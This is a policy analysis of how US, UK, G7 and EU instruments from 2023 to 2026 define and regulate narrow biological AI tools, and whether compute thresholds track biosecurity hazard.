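On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau described the survey in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) but did not name the companies or say whether any of them built biological models. The Defense Production Act prohibits publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence.

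Companies may have had little to report about biology, since no known American model exceeded the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in January 2024. But the duty to report also covered planned training, so if the bureau surveyed EvolutionaryScale, the company might have had to report ESM3, which it announced later that year.

Under the rule proposed on 11 September 2024, companies would have notified the bureau each quarter about large training runs under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the topics the order listed, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

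The draft regulation sets only one compute threshold for models, 10^26 operations. The lower threshold for biological models appears only in the bureau's request for comments, where the bureau says that models trained primarily on biological sequence data "will be addressed in a separate survey". The bureau therefore kept the lower threshold but left it out of the rule, without giving a reason. It also gave no date or draft questions for the survey.

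One possible reason is that the rule was a poor fit for biology. The bureau justified it largely by the defence industry's need for reliable AI in military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and computing clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The bureau would probably have needed different questions for the developers of protein models. This is a guess, and the bureau may instead have run out of time.

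In effect, the bureau postponed the part of the reporting duty that would have covered a known American model. It believed that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", while ESM3 was already well above the biological threshold. Under the proposed rule alone, a company could have trained a protein model with 10^25 operations, a hundred times the biological threshold, without notifying anyone.

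Some of the bureau's definitions would have been useful for biology if the separate survey had adopted them. The order required reports on models only from "companies", which seemed to leave out universities, but the bureau defined a company as any organised group of persons and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. It also counted fine-tuning as training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had still not finalised the rule in mid-November 2024, after Trump had won the presidential election.

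### The AI Safety Institute's request for information

On 4 October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, asked the public for advice on the safe development and use of "chem-bio AI models". NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) defines these as models that help people analyse, predict or create new chemical or biological "sequences, structures, or functions". Its examples include tools for designing proteins, small biomolecules and viral vectors, as well as autonomous experimental platforms.

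This definition has no minimum for compute, parameters or breadth. It covers AlphaFold 2, RFdiffusion and the molecule generator of 2022, none of which is likely to have reached the order's thresholds. It also covers chemistry, for which the order had no lower threshold. But the institute selected models by subject rather than by danger, so the definition also includes a harmless model of plant enzymes. The institute could use such a wide definition because it was only asking for information, and nobody had to test or report anything as a result.

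The questions show how much was still unsettled a year after the order. The institute asked, among other things:

- whether testing methods developed for other AI models would work for chemical and biological ones, and whether each type of tool would need its own tests
- how to evaluate a model built for legitimate purposes that may output harmful designs
- which datasets could make a model more dangerous through fine-tuning
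- what risks arise when a language model operates a specialised tool, or when several tools work together in an automated laboratory
- whether such models could weaken existing safeguards, such as the screening of DNA orders.

The institute planned to use the answers in its approach to biosecurity evaluations. They were due by 3 December 2024, seven weeks before the change of president.

On 15 January 2025, the institute requested comments on an updated draft of its guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The notice, listed in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), cites section 4.1 of the order, a provision separate from the reporting duty. As its title indicates, the guidance covers dual-use foundation models, a category defined in the order that most biological design tools do not fit. Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

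### The revocation and what survived it

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". It removed the instruction for the Commerce Department to collect reports, the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and both compute thresholds for models.

The underlying legal power survived. The Bureau of Industry and Security had based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act and on authority that an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, had delegated to the Commerce Department. A later administration could probably send developers of biological models a mandatory survey without a new law from Congress. A later executive order also restored the funding condition on DNA screening.

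### "Covered frontier model" in the 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, on 2 June 2026. It introduces the term "covered frontier model" but does not define it, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. Instead, it instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold within 60 days, by 1 August.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), specifies that the benchmarks are to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order does not mention biology or chemistry.

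A specialised biological model therefore almost certainly cannot be a covered frontier model. A protein generator has no cyber capabilities to measure, however dangerous its designs might be. A general-purpose model good at both biology and hacking could qualify, but only because of its hacking ability.

Specialised cyber tools are more likely to be covered now than under the 2023 order, which required a report on them only if their training exceeded 10^26 operations. The new test applies to "AI models" and does not require broad capabilities, so a program trained only to find weaknesses in software could qualify. The NSA's director might still interpret the word "frontier" as excluding such a program. Outsiders can't easily check, because the benchmarking process is classified.

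Qualifying also has limited consequences. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, but the order itself already leaves a gap for biological models.

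### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

The former threshold would have identified the right models only if hazard rises with training compute among biological tools. Testing this directly would require a hazard rating and a compute figure for each of many tools. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced hazard ratings in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools.

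*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) divides the field into eight categories, including protein engineering, small biomolecule design, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. It identifies 1,131 tools and assesses 57 of them in detail for misuse-relevant capabilities and for maturity and availability, then combines the results into a composite score.

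| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber, consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the Red tools as high-concern. Some of them could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the highest-rated tools (8 of 13) were fully open source.

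These ratings are reasonable evidence that some specialised tools deserve closer attention than others, and that several of the most worrying ones are freely available. They do not show that 23% of all biological AI is dangerous, because the researchers selected state-of-the-art tools. They also do not measure what an attacker could achieve. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, for example by interactive testing.

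The composite score also mixes what a tool can do with how easy it is to obtain. If a developer withdrew a tool from public access, its score could fall even though its capabilities had not changed. The high share of open-source tools in the Red group may therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

A Red rating does not measure how much risk a new tool adds to what existing technology already made possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that this added risk was hard to measure because the field had few standard benchmarks or risk assessments.

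Outside researchers cannot use the index to test the compute threshold directly. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues observe in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which finalist tools it assessed. Keeping a list of the most misusable tools private is sensible for security, but it prevents outside researchers from looking up how much compute each one took to train.

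RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously with the help of automated searches. A public website will carry summaries, and governments will have access to more detailed assessments. Developers will have a calculator that estimates a model's risk from its characteristics and their release plans. RAND stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

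### Training compute as a guide to hazard

Epoch AI has collected far more data since its early-2024 analysis of the threshold. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from February 2026, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Epoch AI searched databases for papers, used language models to filter some 34,000 candidates and extract details, and manually reviewed the 72 most notable models.

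Epoch AI had training compute estimates for only a small subset of the biological models. These ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and most of that range is below the order's biological threshold. Epoch AI concluded that compute does not appear to be the main constraint on what biological models can do, and that it "might be even less relevant" for capabilities related to misuse. Data availability and quality seemed to matter more. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* also describes the effects of scale on biological models as "modest or inconsistent".

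In its earlier analysis, however, Epoch AI found that protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text, had benefited greatly from more compute. xTrimoPGLM outperformed Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. Both findings could hold if compute helps to rank models of the same type but not models of different types. A regulator could then learn something by comparing the compute used for two protein language models, but little by comparing one of them with a tool that predicts how a virus will mutate. Better performance on ordinary protein benchmarks also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more hazardous.

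Fine-tuning further weakens the connection between a model's training compute and its potential for misuse. Adapting a model to a specific task with a small dataset usually adds little compute, but it could change that potential considerably. Of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database, 253 were adapted from an existing model, and 58 of these were built on ESM-2. Even the largest version of ESM-2 was below the threshold.

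None of these surveys measures the relationship between compute and hazard across a common set of tools. Indirect evidence suggests that any relationship is weak, and it is not strong enough to justify treating a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations as safe.

### Safeguards on large and small models

The surveys also recorded safeguards, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or restricting who can use a model. In Epoch AI's 2026 database, only 3.2% of models had any documented safeguards. The share was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. Only 2.5% of all models had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

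Many of the models may have no plausible use in a weapon, so a developer's failure to document safeguards is not necessarily negligent. Epoch AI relied mainly on published papers, which may omit precautions that a developer took. It also did not assess whether the documented safeguards worked. For example, if a developer leaves dangerous data out of training but publishes the model's weights, someone else can fine-tune the model to restore the missing capability.

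Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable biological models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards. EvolutionaryScale had filtered certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the open version of ESM3. A compute threshold would have required reports mainly from developers like EvolutionaryScale, which already took some precautions, and would have missed most of the smaller tools, which rarely have safeguards.

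### Whether compute was a reasonable trigger

Critics of compute thresholds for biology can point to dangerous tools that need little compute and to large models that pose little danger. Zakaria adds that developers can build many biological design tools with modest resources and open data, so controls designed for the huge computing clusters behind leading chatbots may not affect them.

Defenders of the threshold can fairly point out that it was an interim trigger for reporting, not a finding that a model was dangerous or a limit on its release. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, whereas the Global Risk Index required a team of specialists to assess 57 finished tools. The order also required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly, and the proposed rule repeated that intention.

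This reply is more convincing for large harmless models than for small dangerous ones. An unnecessary report on a model of plant enzymes means some paperwork for its developer. But if nobody has to report a small tool that can help make a virus more dangerous, the government learns nothing from the rule about the risk it most needs to know about.

Compute is also easier for a developer to calculate than for a government to verify. Epoch AI could estimate it for only 163 of the 361 biological models in an earlier version of its dataset. Their varied designs make compute harder to estimate than for language models. A government would therefore depend largely on developers to identify themselves, though it would have the same problem with most other criteria.

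More models would have crossed a fixed threshold over time. Epoch AI estimated that compute was growing 3.7-fold a year for the leading protein language models and 2.2-fold for the leading specialised protein models, both with wide margins of error. At these rates, models trained with a tenth of the threshold would have successors above it in a little under two years for protein language models and about three years for specialised ones. This growth applies only to the largest models of each type, so it would not push a small tool trained for one narrow task over the threshold.

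Regulators could instead base a rule on data, which would be closer to what seems to limit these models. In August 2026, a RAND report recommended protecting biological tools and datasets as part of a wider plan against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A rule based on data would work less well if models can learn about dangerous viruses from the sequences of distantly related organisms, which *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* treats as an open question.

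The strongest argument for the compute threshold was that the Commerce Department could revise it by adding a test of capability or data, or by setting a lower figure for particular types of tool. In September 2024 the department invited comments on its thresholds, but it left the biological one at 10^23 and deferred it to the separate survey.

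## The UK summit documents and their explicit mention of narrow AI

Of the five instruments, only the UK government's documents for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, explicitly included narrow AI in their scope. The three most important are an introduction to the summit, a discussion paper, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the first day. The wording on narrow AI changed between September and November, and the summit's eventual output was almost entirely about general-purpose models.

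### The introduction and its scope diagram

On 4 September, the UK government announced that it planned to use the summit to discuss "the most powerful AI systems". The announcement did not mention narrow AI. Its one example of a danger was easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity, a risk that comes more from chatbots than from biological design tools.

The UK government published its introduction to the summit three weeks later, on 25 September, and now chose systems by the risks they might pose. It placed the most dangerous capabilities at the frontier of general-purpose AI and "in some cases specific narrow AI which can hold potentially dangerous capabilities". It expected such cases to be few, and elsewhere wrote of "very specific narrow systems". The government kept updating the introduction until 31 October, but the mention of narrow AI was not a late addition.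 The phrase about very specific systems already appears in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, published weeks before the summit.

A diagram sorts AI into four groups.

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk narrow systems |
| General-purpose models | Frontier AI, such as the leading language models | Foundation models behind the frontier |

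The two rows use different tests. Narrow systems are in scope because of the harm they could do, regardless of how they rank among similar systems, while general-purpose models are in scope because they match or exceed the best models of the day. Oddly, this means a general-purpose model a generation behind the leaders is out of scope even if it could help someone make a weapon, while a narrow model with the same capability is in scope.

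The government did not explain how to decide whether a narrow system was dangerous. This hardly mattered for its purposes, because the diagram set the scope of a two-day meeting and did not require developers to test or report anything.

### The government's reasons and its two meanings of "narrow"

The UK government gave two reasons for considering narrow AI. It could not know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be", or how much risk would come from general AI using narrow AI as a tool. For example, a chatbot might run a protein design program for someone who lacked the skill to run it alone. Both reasons concern uncertainty about the future, and the government did not cite the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 or any other existing system.

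The paragraph containing these reasons is confusing because it starts with a different topic, the risks of frontier AI "in use cases". The government wrote that it was important to consider these risks, and added that "we refer to this sometimes as narrow AI systems". In that sense, a recruitment tool built on GPT-4 is narrow even though the model inside it is general.

The glossary at the end of the introduction defines narrow AI in the ordinary way, as AI designed for a specific task, whose learning does not automatically carry over to other tasks. RFdiffusion fits this definition, but the recruitment tool does not. The diagram must use the same definition, since its example is bioengineering models. The reason given about tools also makes better sense under this definition. But someone who read only the paragraph on use cases could reasonably conclude that by narrow AI the government meant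 particular applications of chatbots.

### The discussion paper's coverage of biological tools

On 25 October the UK government published its discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, with the same diagram near the beginning. Just below the diagram, the government wrote that the paper's "limited focus" left out "powerful narrow AI systems like AlphaGo, AlphaFold or DALL·E 3".

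The diagram puts dangerous bioengineering models within the summit's scope, while the sentence below it excludes AlphaFold, a biological model, from the paper. Strictly speaking, the two are consistent, because the summit's scope could be wider than the paper's. The government also stressed that the paper was not a statement of policy. Even so, participants received a long paper on one of the two kinds of AI in the diagram and no equivalent on the other. The government's reason was that these narrow systems "cannot perform as wide a variety of tasks", which is a test of generality. It treated a program that plays Go and a program that predicts protein structures alike, although only the second has any connection with biological weapons.

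AlphaFold 2 nevertheless appears later in the paper, with RFdiffusion, in a four-sentence passage on biological design tools. The government wrote that such tools could already design new proteins with a single simple function, and could help people engineer biological agents with a chosen combination of properties. It also raised the problem of open release. It added that frontier AI can operate specialised systems and make them more accessible, and might later have similar abilities itself.

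The passage is mainly about the effects of combining general models with design tools, so it adds some detail to the introduction's point about tools. It does not consider what a skilled group could do with a design tool alone, which was Sandbrink's main concern about such tools.

The government was cautious in judging the risk from general models too. It reported that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to biological risk, and that studies had not yet compared frontier AI with ordinary web search. It also thought significant barriers remained to novel laboratory work.

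### Changes between the draft and the Declaration

The UK circulated a draft Declaration dated 16 October. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported parts of it for Bloomberg, including a sentence on narrow AI close to the one in the introduction. The UK government published the final version, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), on behalf of the participants.

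| | Draft of 16 October | Declaration of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Where risks arise | At the "frontier" of general-purpose AI | At the "frontier" of AI, understood as highly capable general-purpose models |
| Words on narrow AI | "in some cases specific narrow AI that could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Comparison with other models | None | "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

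The comparison was not in the earlier draft passage printed in The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), where the sentence ends with "dangerous capabilities".

The negotiators also removed the word "dangerous", which appears four times in the leaked parts of the draft and nowhere in the Declaration. One phrase changed from "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" to "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". The change to the narrow AI clause was therefore part of a general softening and probably had nothing to do with specialised systems. Taken literally, it widened the clause to include harmful systems that few people would call dangerous, such as a recruitment program that discriminates. The rest of the Declaration's paragraph points to more serious cases, since the signatories were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and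 biotechnology and warned of catastrophic harm.

The Declaration uses "relevant" in place of "in some cases" but does not specify what a narrow system must be relevant to. Presumably it means the safety risks that the sentence describes.

### Whether "match or exceed" limits narrow AI

The Declaration's sentence first describes general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks, then mentions narrow AI between two dashes, and ends with "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It is unclear whether this ending also applies to narrow AI.

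The dashes suggest that it does not. Without the words between them, the sentence gives nearly the same definition of frontier AI that the UK had used since September. It seems to be that definition with narrow AI inserted in the middle. In that case, a narrow system only has to meet a hazard test, as in the diagram.

The word order suggests the opposite. The closing comparison comes after both kinds of AI and directly after "capabilities that cause harm", and it is natural to compare capabilities with capabilities. A comparison meant only for general-purpose models could have been placed before the mention of narrow AI.

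If the comparison does apply to narrow AI, its effect depends on what the narrow system has to match:

- the best general models across all tasks, which no specialised system could do, so the mention of narrow AI would be pointless
- the best general models at the specialised system's own task, which most competent tools could do in 2023, since GPT-4 was no rival to RFdiffusion at designing proteins
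- the best specialised systems in the same field, which would exclude the second-best tool for designing toxins even if it was almost as dangerous as the best.

Only the last of these would exclude many hazardous systems while leaving some in scope. It is also hard to find in the text, because the signatories referred to "today's most advanced models" without mentioning fields.

The drafting history makes the reading based on the dashes more likely, at least as an account of what the UK meant. Other signatories may have understood the sentence differently. The Declaration is a political statement that no court or agency interprets, so nobody has had to decide which reading is correct.

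### Whether "frontier AI" includes narrow systems

The same sentence is ambiguous in a second way, which has more practical effect. It may mean that the frontier of AI consists of general-purpose models and some narrow systems, or that risks arise at the frontier and, separately, from some narrow systems.

Whether "frontier" AI includes narrow systems matters because the Declaration does not mention narrow AI again. The signatories said that developers of "frontier AI capabilities" have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluation. They also agreed an agenda on "frontier AI risk" and resolved to support a research network on "frontier AI safety". If the frontier includes narrow systems, all of this applies to the developer of a dangerous protein model. If it does not, the signatories recognised a risk from narrow AI but agreed very little about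 how to address it.

The draft referred to the frontier "of general-purpose AI", which clearly kept narrow AI separate, while the Declaration refers to the frontier "of AI". This change slightly favours reading the Declaration as including narrow systems. But the UK defined frontier AI as general-purpose in the introduction and the discussion paper, and returned to that definition in February 2024. Most participants probably understood the term that way.

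The signatories encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate "potentially harmful capabilities". That sentence does not include the word "frontier", so a laboratory with a hazardous design tool could be a relevant actor on either reading. The request is mild and limited to transparency that suits the context.

### Who wanted narrow AI included

The published record does not show who asked for narrow AI to be included, and it gives no reasons beyond the two in the introduction. Narrow AI was added to the documents between 4 and 25 September, when the government was consulting other countries, AI companies and civil society groups. It was already in the UK's October draft, so other governments did not add it when they negotiated the final text. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration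 on frontier AI safety and consistency with the EU's own legislation, neither of which concerned narrow AI.

The UK government later summarised the views it heard at 24 events before the summit. The summary contains no request to cover specialised systems, but it omits some views and all of the government's private talks with companies and other countries.

Biosecurity specialists are an obvious possible influence, since they had been writing about biological design tools for months, but the evidence is thin. In *Urgent steps needed to safeguard rapidly advancing AI bioscience technologies*, an announcement from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, Yassif welcomed the summit's agenda and the US executive order for their "important biosecurity elements". That statement dates from the end of October and doesn't show that specialists had any influence in September.

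### Complaints that the scope was too small

Critics wanted the summit to cover more, but they rarely had protein models in mind. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, published *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023) on 7 September, before the introduction came out. The paper urged the government to "keep a wide variety of AI systems in scope". It argued that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier, and that a frontier keeps moving, which makes it "a poor target for regulation". It added that a system far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting.

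These arguments would support covering hazardous specialised systems, but the examples were discrimination in sifting job applications, crashes of self-driving cars, poor labour practices in the AI supply chain and the concentration of economic power. The institute repeated its objection after the introduction appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy.

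Vice President Harris made a similar point in a speech at the US embassy in London on the first day of the summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes her example of an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. She asked whether that was not "existential for him".

Such an algorithm is a specialised system that does serious harm. Unless the government had been willing to call it dangerous, it could only have counted as a "low-risk narrow system" in the UK's diagram. The government limited the summit to the risks of misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and of loss of control over advanced systems. So the critics and the government both had specialised systems in mind, but they were concerned about different harms.

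The government had anticipated the complaint, writing in the introduction that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or the potential for mass automation. It thought existing international processes, such as those of the OECD and the Council of Europe, and national policies were best placed to address them. For the UK, it pointed to its white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes".

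Dividing the work between forums was a fair answer for a meeting of around 100 people. Edwards's reply weakened that answer in the UK's case, because the government was referring critics to a policy that imposed no new rules. The argument was about social harms, and nobody in it asked what the summit would do about narrow AI with dangerous capabilities.

### How lawyers and analysts read the scope

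Several professional readers missed or misread the mention of narrow AI. In *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, two lawyers at Allen & Overy, told clients that the government had excluded narrow systems such as DALL·E 3 "from the summit scope". They based this on the discussion paper's sentence about AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3, but that sentence limits only the paper's scope, not the summit's. They were probably right about DALL·E 3, which the government would most likely have considered a low-risk narrow system. But a client that developed bioengineering models would have wrongly concluded that the summit didn't cover them.

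*The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI* (2023), by Bristows, another law firm, describes the summit as a meeting about the next generation of large language models. It discusses narrow models only to explain that the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* left them out of its definition. Since Bristows also says that much of the summit's focus came from that white paper, its readers would naturally have assumed that the UK had left out narrow models too.

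Michael Frank, writing for CSIS, praised the UK for being "precise" in limiting the summit to foundation models at the research frontier. He noted in the same commentary that the US executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models, but he did not connect such models with the UK's scope. Pinsent Masons, a third law firm, quoted the Declaration's clause on narrow AI in full, but introduced it as a description of the risks of frontier AI.

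These readers were careless about one clause, but their overall impression was reasonable, because the government used the term "frontier AI" very often and mentioned narrow AI only a few times.

### Narrow AI in the summit's results

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the chairs' summaries of the first day's eight roundtables. It does not mention narrow AI or biological design tools. The first roundtable dealt with misuse, including risks to biosecurity. Its participants concluded that GPT-4 and equivalent systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to cause harm, such as by designing biological or chemical weapons. The second roundtable came closest to discussing specialised systems. Its participants noted that frontier models will be able to connect to other systems and so become more capable. Each summary has only a few points, so participants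 may have discussed design tools even though the summaries don't mention them.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also does not mention narrow AI. The summit's main practical result was a plan for governments to test next-generation models before release, with the support of the companies that develop them. Participants also discussed stronger measures for later meetings, including a presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, possibly above certain capability thresholds. That idea could work for a specialised model, but the UK presented all of these measures as ways to build "safe frontier AI".

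Before the summit, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked seven companies to publish their safety policies in nine areas, such as testing models, securing their weights and controlling training data. The companies were in effect the same seven that had signed the White House commitments in July. All of them published policies by 27 October.

The last of these areas would suit biological models well, because a developer can leave pathogen sequences out of the training data, as EvolutionaryScale later did for the open version of ESM3. But the government described all nine as processes for frontier AI, and it wrote only to companies known for general models. Google DeepMind could answer the request in full without discussing AlphaFold, and the government asked nothing of the universities that build many of the design tools.

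### "Highly capable narrow AI" in the February 2024 paper

Three months after the summit, the UK government returned to specialised systems in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation on the white paper. The response distinguished highly capable general-purpose AI, "highly capable narrow AI" and AI agents. It defined highly capable narrow AI as foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, "normally within a specific field such as biology", and match or exceed the most advanced models then available. The government expected them to show superhuman abilities at those tasks.

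This category is smaller than the one in the summit diagram, which covered narrow AI with dangerous capabilities of any kind. The 2024 definition depends on performance and type of model, and no longer on danger. A small program that helps make a virus more harmful might be neither a foundation model nor the best of its kind, in which case the definition would exclude it. The definition also explicitly applies the "match or exceed" comparison to narrow AI, which the Declaration had left in doubt.

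The term "foundation model" is also a problem, because the same paper's glossary defines such models as adaptable to "a wide range of tasks", which is hard to reconcile with a narrow set of tasks. The government may have meant models such as ESM3 that can do many things within one science. On that reading, the category would include the largest protein language models but exclude many smaller design tools.

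The government proposed to consider new binding duties for developers of general-purpose systems first. It argued that existing regulation covers these systems least, because they are used in many sectors and do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit. It considered narrow systems "more likely" to come under an existing regulator, but said they might still need "a different set of interventions" if they had potentially dangerous capabilities. It promised to keep gathering evidence on this. Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, a law firm's summary, concludes that any binding requirements would for now apply only to the very small number of organisations able to develop highly capable general-purpose systems.

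The argument about regulators works for many narrow systems. The medical device regulator, for instance, oversees programs that read medical scans. The argument works less well for a protein design tool that a university publishes for research, and the government did not name a regulator that would check such a tool for weapons risks. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar assumption in July 2023, when they left dangerous narrow models to other laws.

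Near its start, the 2024 paper gives an example of misuse involving a specialised system. The government warned that someone could gain access to a model designed for drug discovery and use it "to create harmful compounds", much as the researchers had done with their molecule generator in 2022. It proposed no duty for the developer of such a model. Its closest practical measure was to make screening synthetic DNA a priority for 2024, which would not stop someone from making a small toxic molecule.

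### The AI Safety Institute's remit

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit to test advanced models and do research. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities" and examine "new types of AI". Neither phrase excludes specialised systems, so the institute could have tested a leading protein model. Its first priority for testing was dual-use capabilities, including those in biological and chemical science.

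The AI Safety Institute's circumstances favoured testing general models. It relied on leading AI companies for early access to unreleased systems, and in February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers. It planned to measure, among other properties, whether a system lowers barriers for a human attacker, which suits a chatbot better than a tool for experts. But it would not have needed permission to test the many freely available design tools.

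The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that later worked on the Global Risk Index, called on the institute to assess the risks of biological tools. It noted that people had already begun to address biological misuse of frontier models, and argued that biological tools, as "narrow, specialist AI", would probably need different measures. It also warned against restrictions that would unduly hinder useful research.

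The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and belongs to the Cabinet Office. It describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of "advanced AI", a term that could still include specialised systems. The work it featured on its website in 2026 included a report on overseeing AI systems, measurements of the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can complete, and an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

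## The same example systems tested against all five texts

To make the scope clauses easier to compare, the table below applies them to the same six systems. Three come from chemistry and biology: a small model that generates toxic molecules, like the one from 2022, AlphaFold 2, and a protein or genome model trained with more than 10^23 operations. The others are an image generator better than DALL-E 2, a hypothetical program that finds software flaws and, as a control, a general language model more capable than GPT-4.

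The table assumes that a company releases each system in the United States and the EU and has accepted the voluntary texts. It also assumes that the molecule generator and the flaw finder are good enough to help an attacker, that both took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that the flaw finder only reports where a weakness is.

A system is "covered" if a text's main provisions apply to it. Those provisions are the model-specific commitments in the White House text of July 2023, the eleven actions in the G7 code, the reporting duty in the US order and the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The UK documents imposed no duties, so for them a system is covered if it falls within the summit's scope, as the government's introduction and diagram defined it.

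| System | White House | G7 code | US order | EU AI Act | UK summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator of toxic molecules | Not covered | Arguable, probably no | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| AlphaFold 2 | Not covered | Arguable, probably yes | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Protein or genome model above 10^23 operations | Arguable, probably no | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably no | Arguable, probably yes |
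| Image generator better than DALL-E 2 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Arguable, probably yes | Not covered |
| Specialised finder of software flaws | Not covered | Arguable, probably yes | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| General language model beyond GPT-4 | Covered | Covered | Arguable | Covered | Covered |

### The arguable results

In the G7 column, all four arguable results depend on how broadly one reads "including". Crouse (2023), in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, a news report published three days after the code, read it broadly, writing that the code "focuses on but is not limited to" foundation models and generative AI. On that reading, AlphaFold 2 and the flaw finder qualify if they are among the most advanced systems of their kind. The case for the large protein model is stronger, because it is generative and its developers would probably call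 it a foundation model. The case for the small molecule generator is the weakest, because nothing suggests that it led its field.

Whether the White House text covers the protein model depends on whether protein design has its own frontier, as image generation does. The word "overall" suggests that it does not. Even if protein design had its own frontier, AlphaFold 2 would not be covered, because a model has to exceed the frontier and AlphaFold 2 was the frontier. AlphaFold 2 may not be generative either. The White House's executive order three months later defined generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to produce synthetic content, which fits RFdiffusion well but AlphaFold 2 poorly.

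The White House text does not cover the flaw finder because the system only reports weaknesses. If it also wrote code to exploit them, it would be generative, and its developer would face the same argument about separate frontiers.

The US order required the developer to report the protein model if the lower threshold was an independent rule, which is the better reading. Whether the language model had to be reported depends on its training compute, not on how the order is interpreted. GPT-4 reportedly took about a fifth of the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. With better data or algorithms, a company could have surpassed GPT-4 using twice its training compute and still not have had to report the new model. Therefore, only four of the five texts are certain to cover even the language model, which serves as the control.

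The EU result for the protein model depends on whether a model can be general within a single science. The European Commission's criterion suggests not, since it is based on whether a model generates language, images or video. An image generator meets that criterion if it turns text into images and took more than 10^23 operations to train, though the Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this "is not an absolute rule". Even then, its developer would mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, if it released the model under a free and open-source licence and met certain other conditions.

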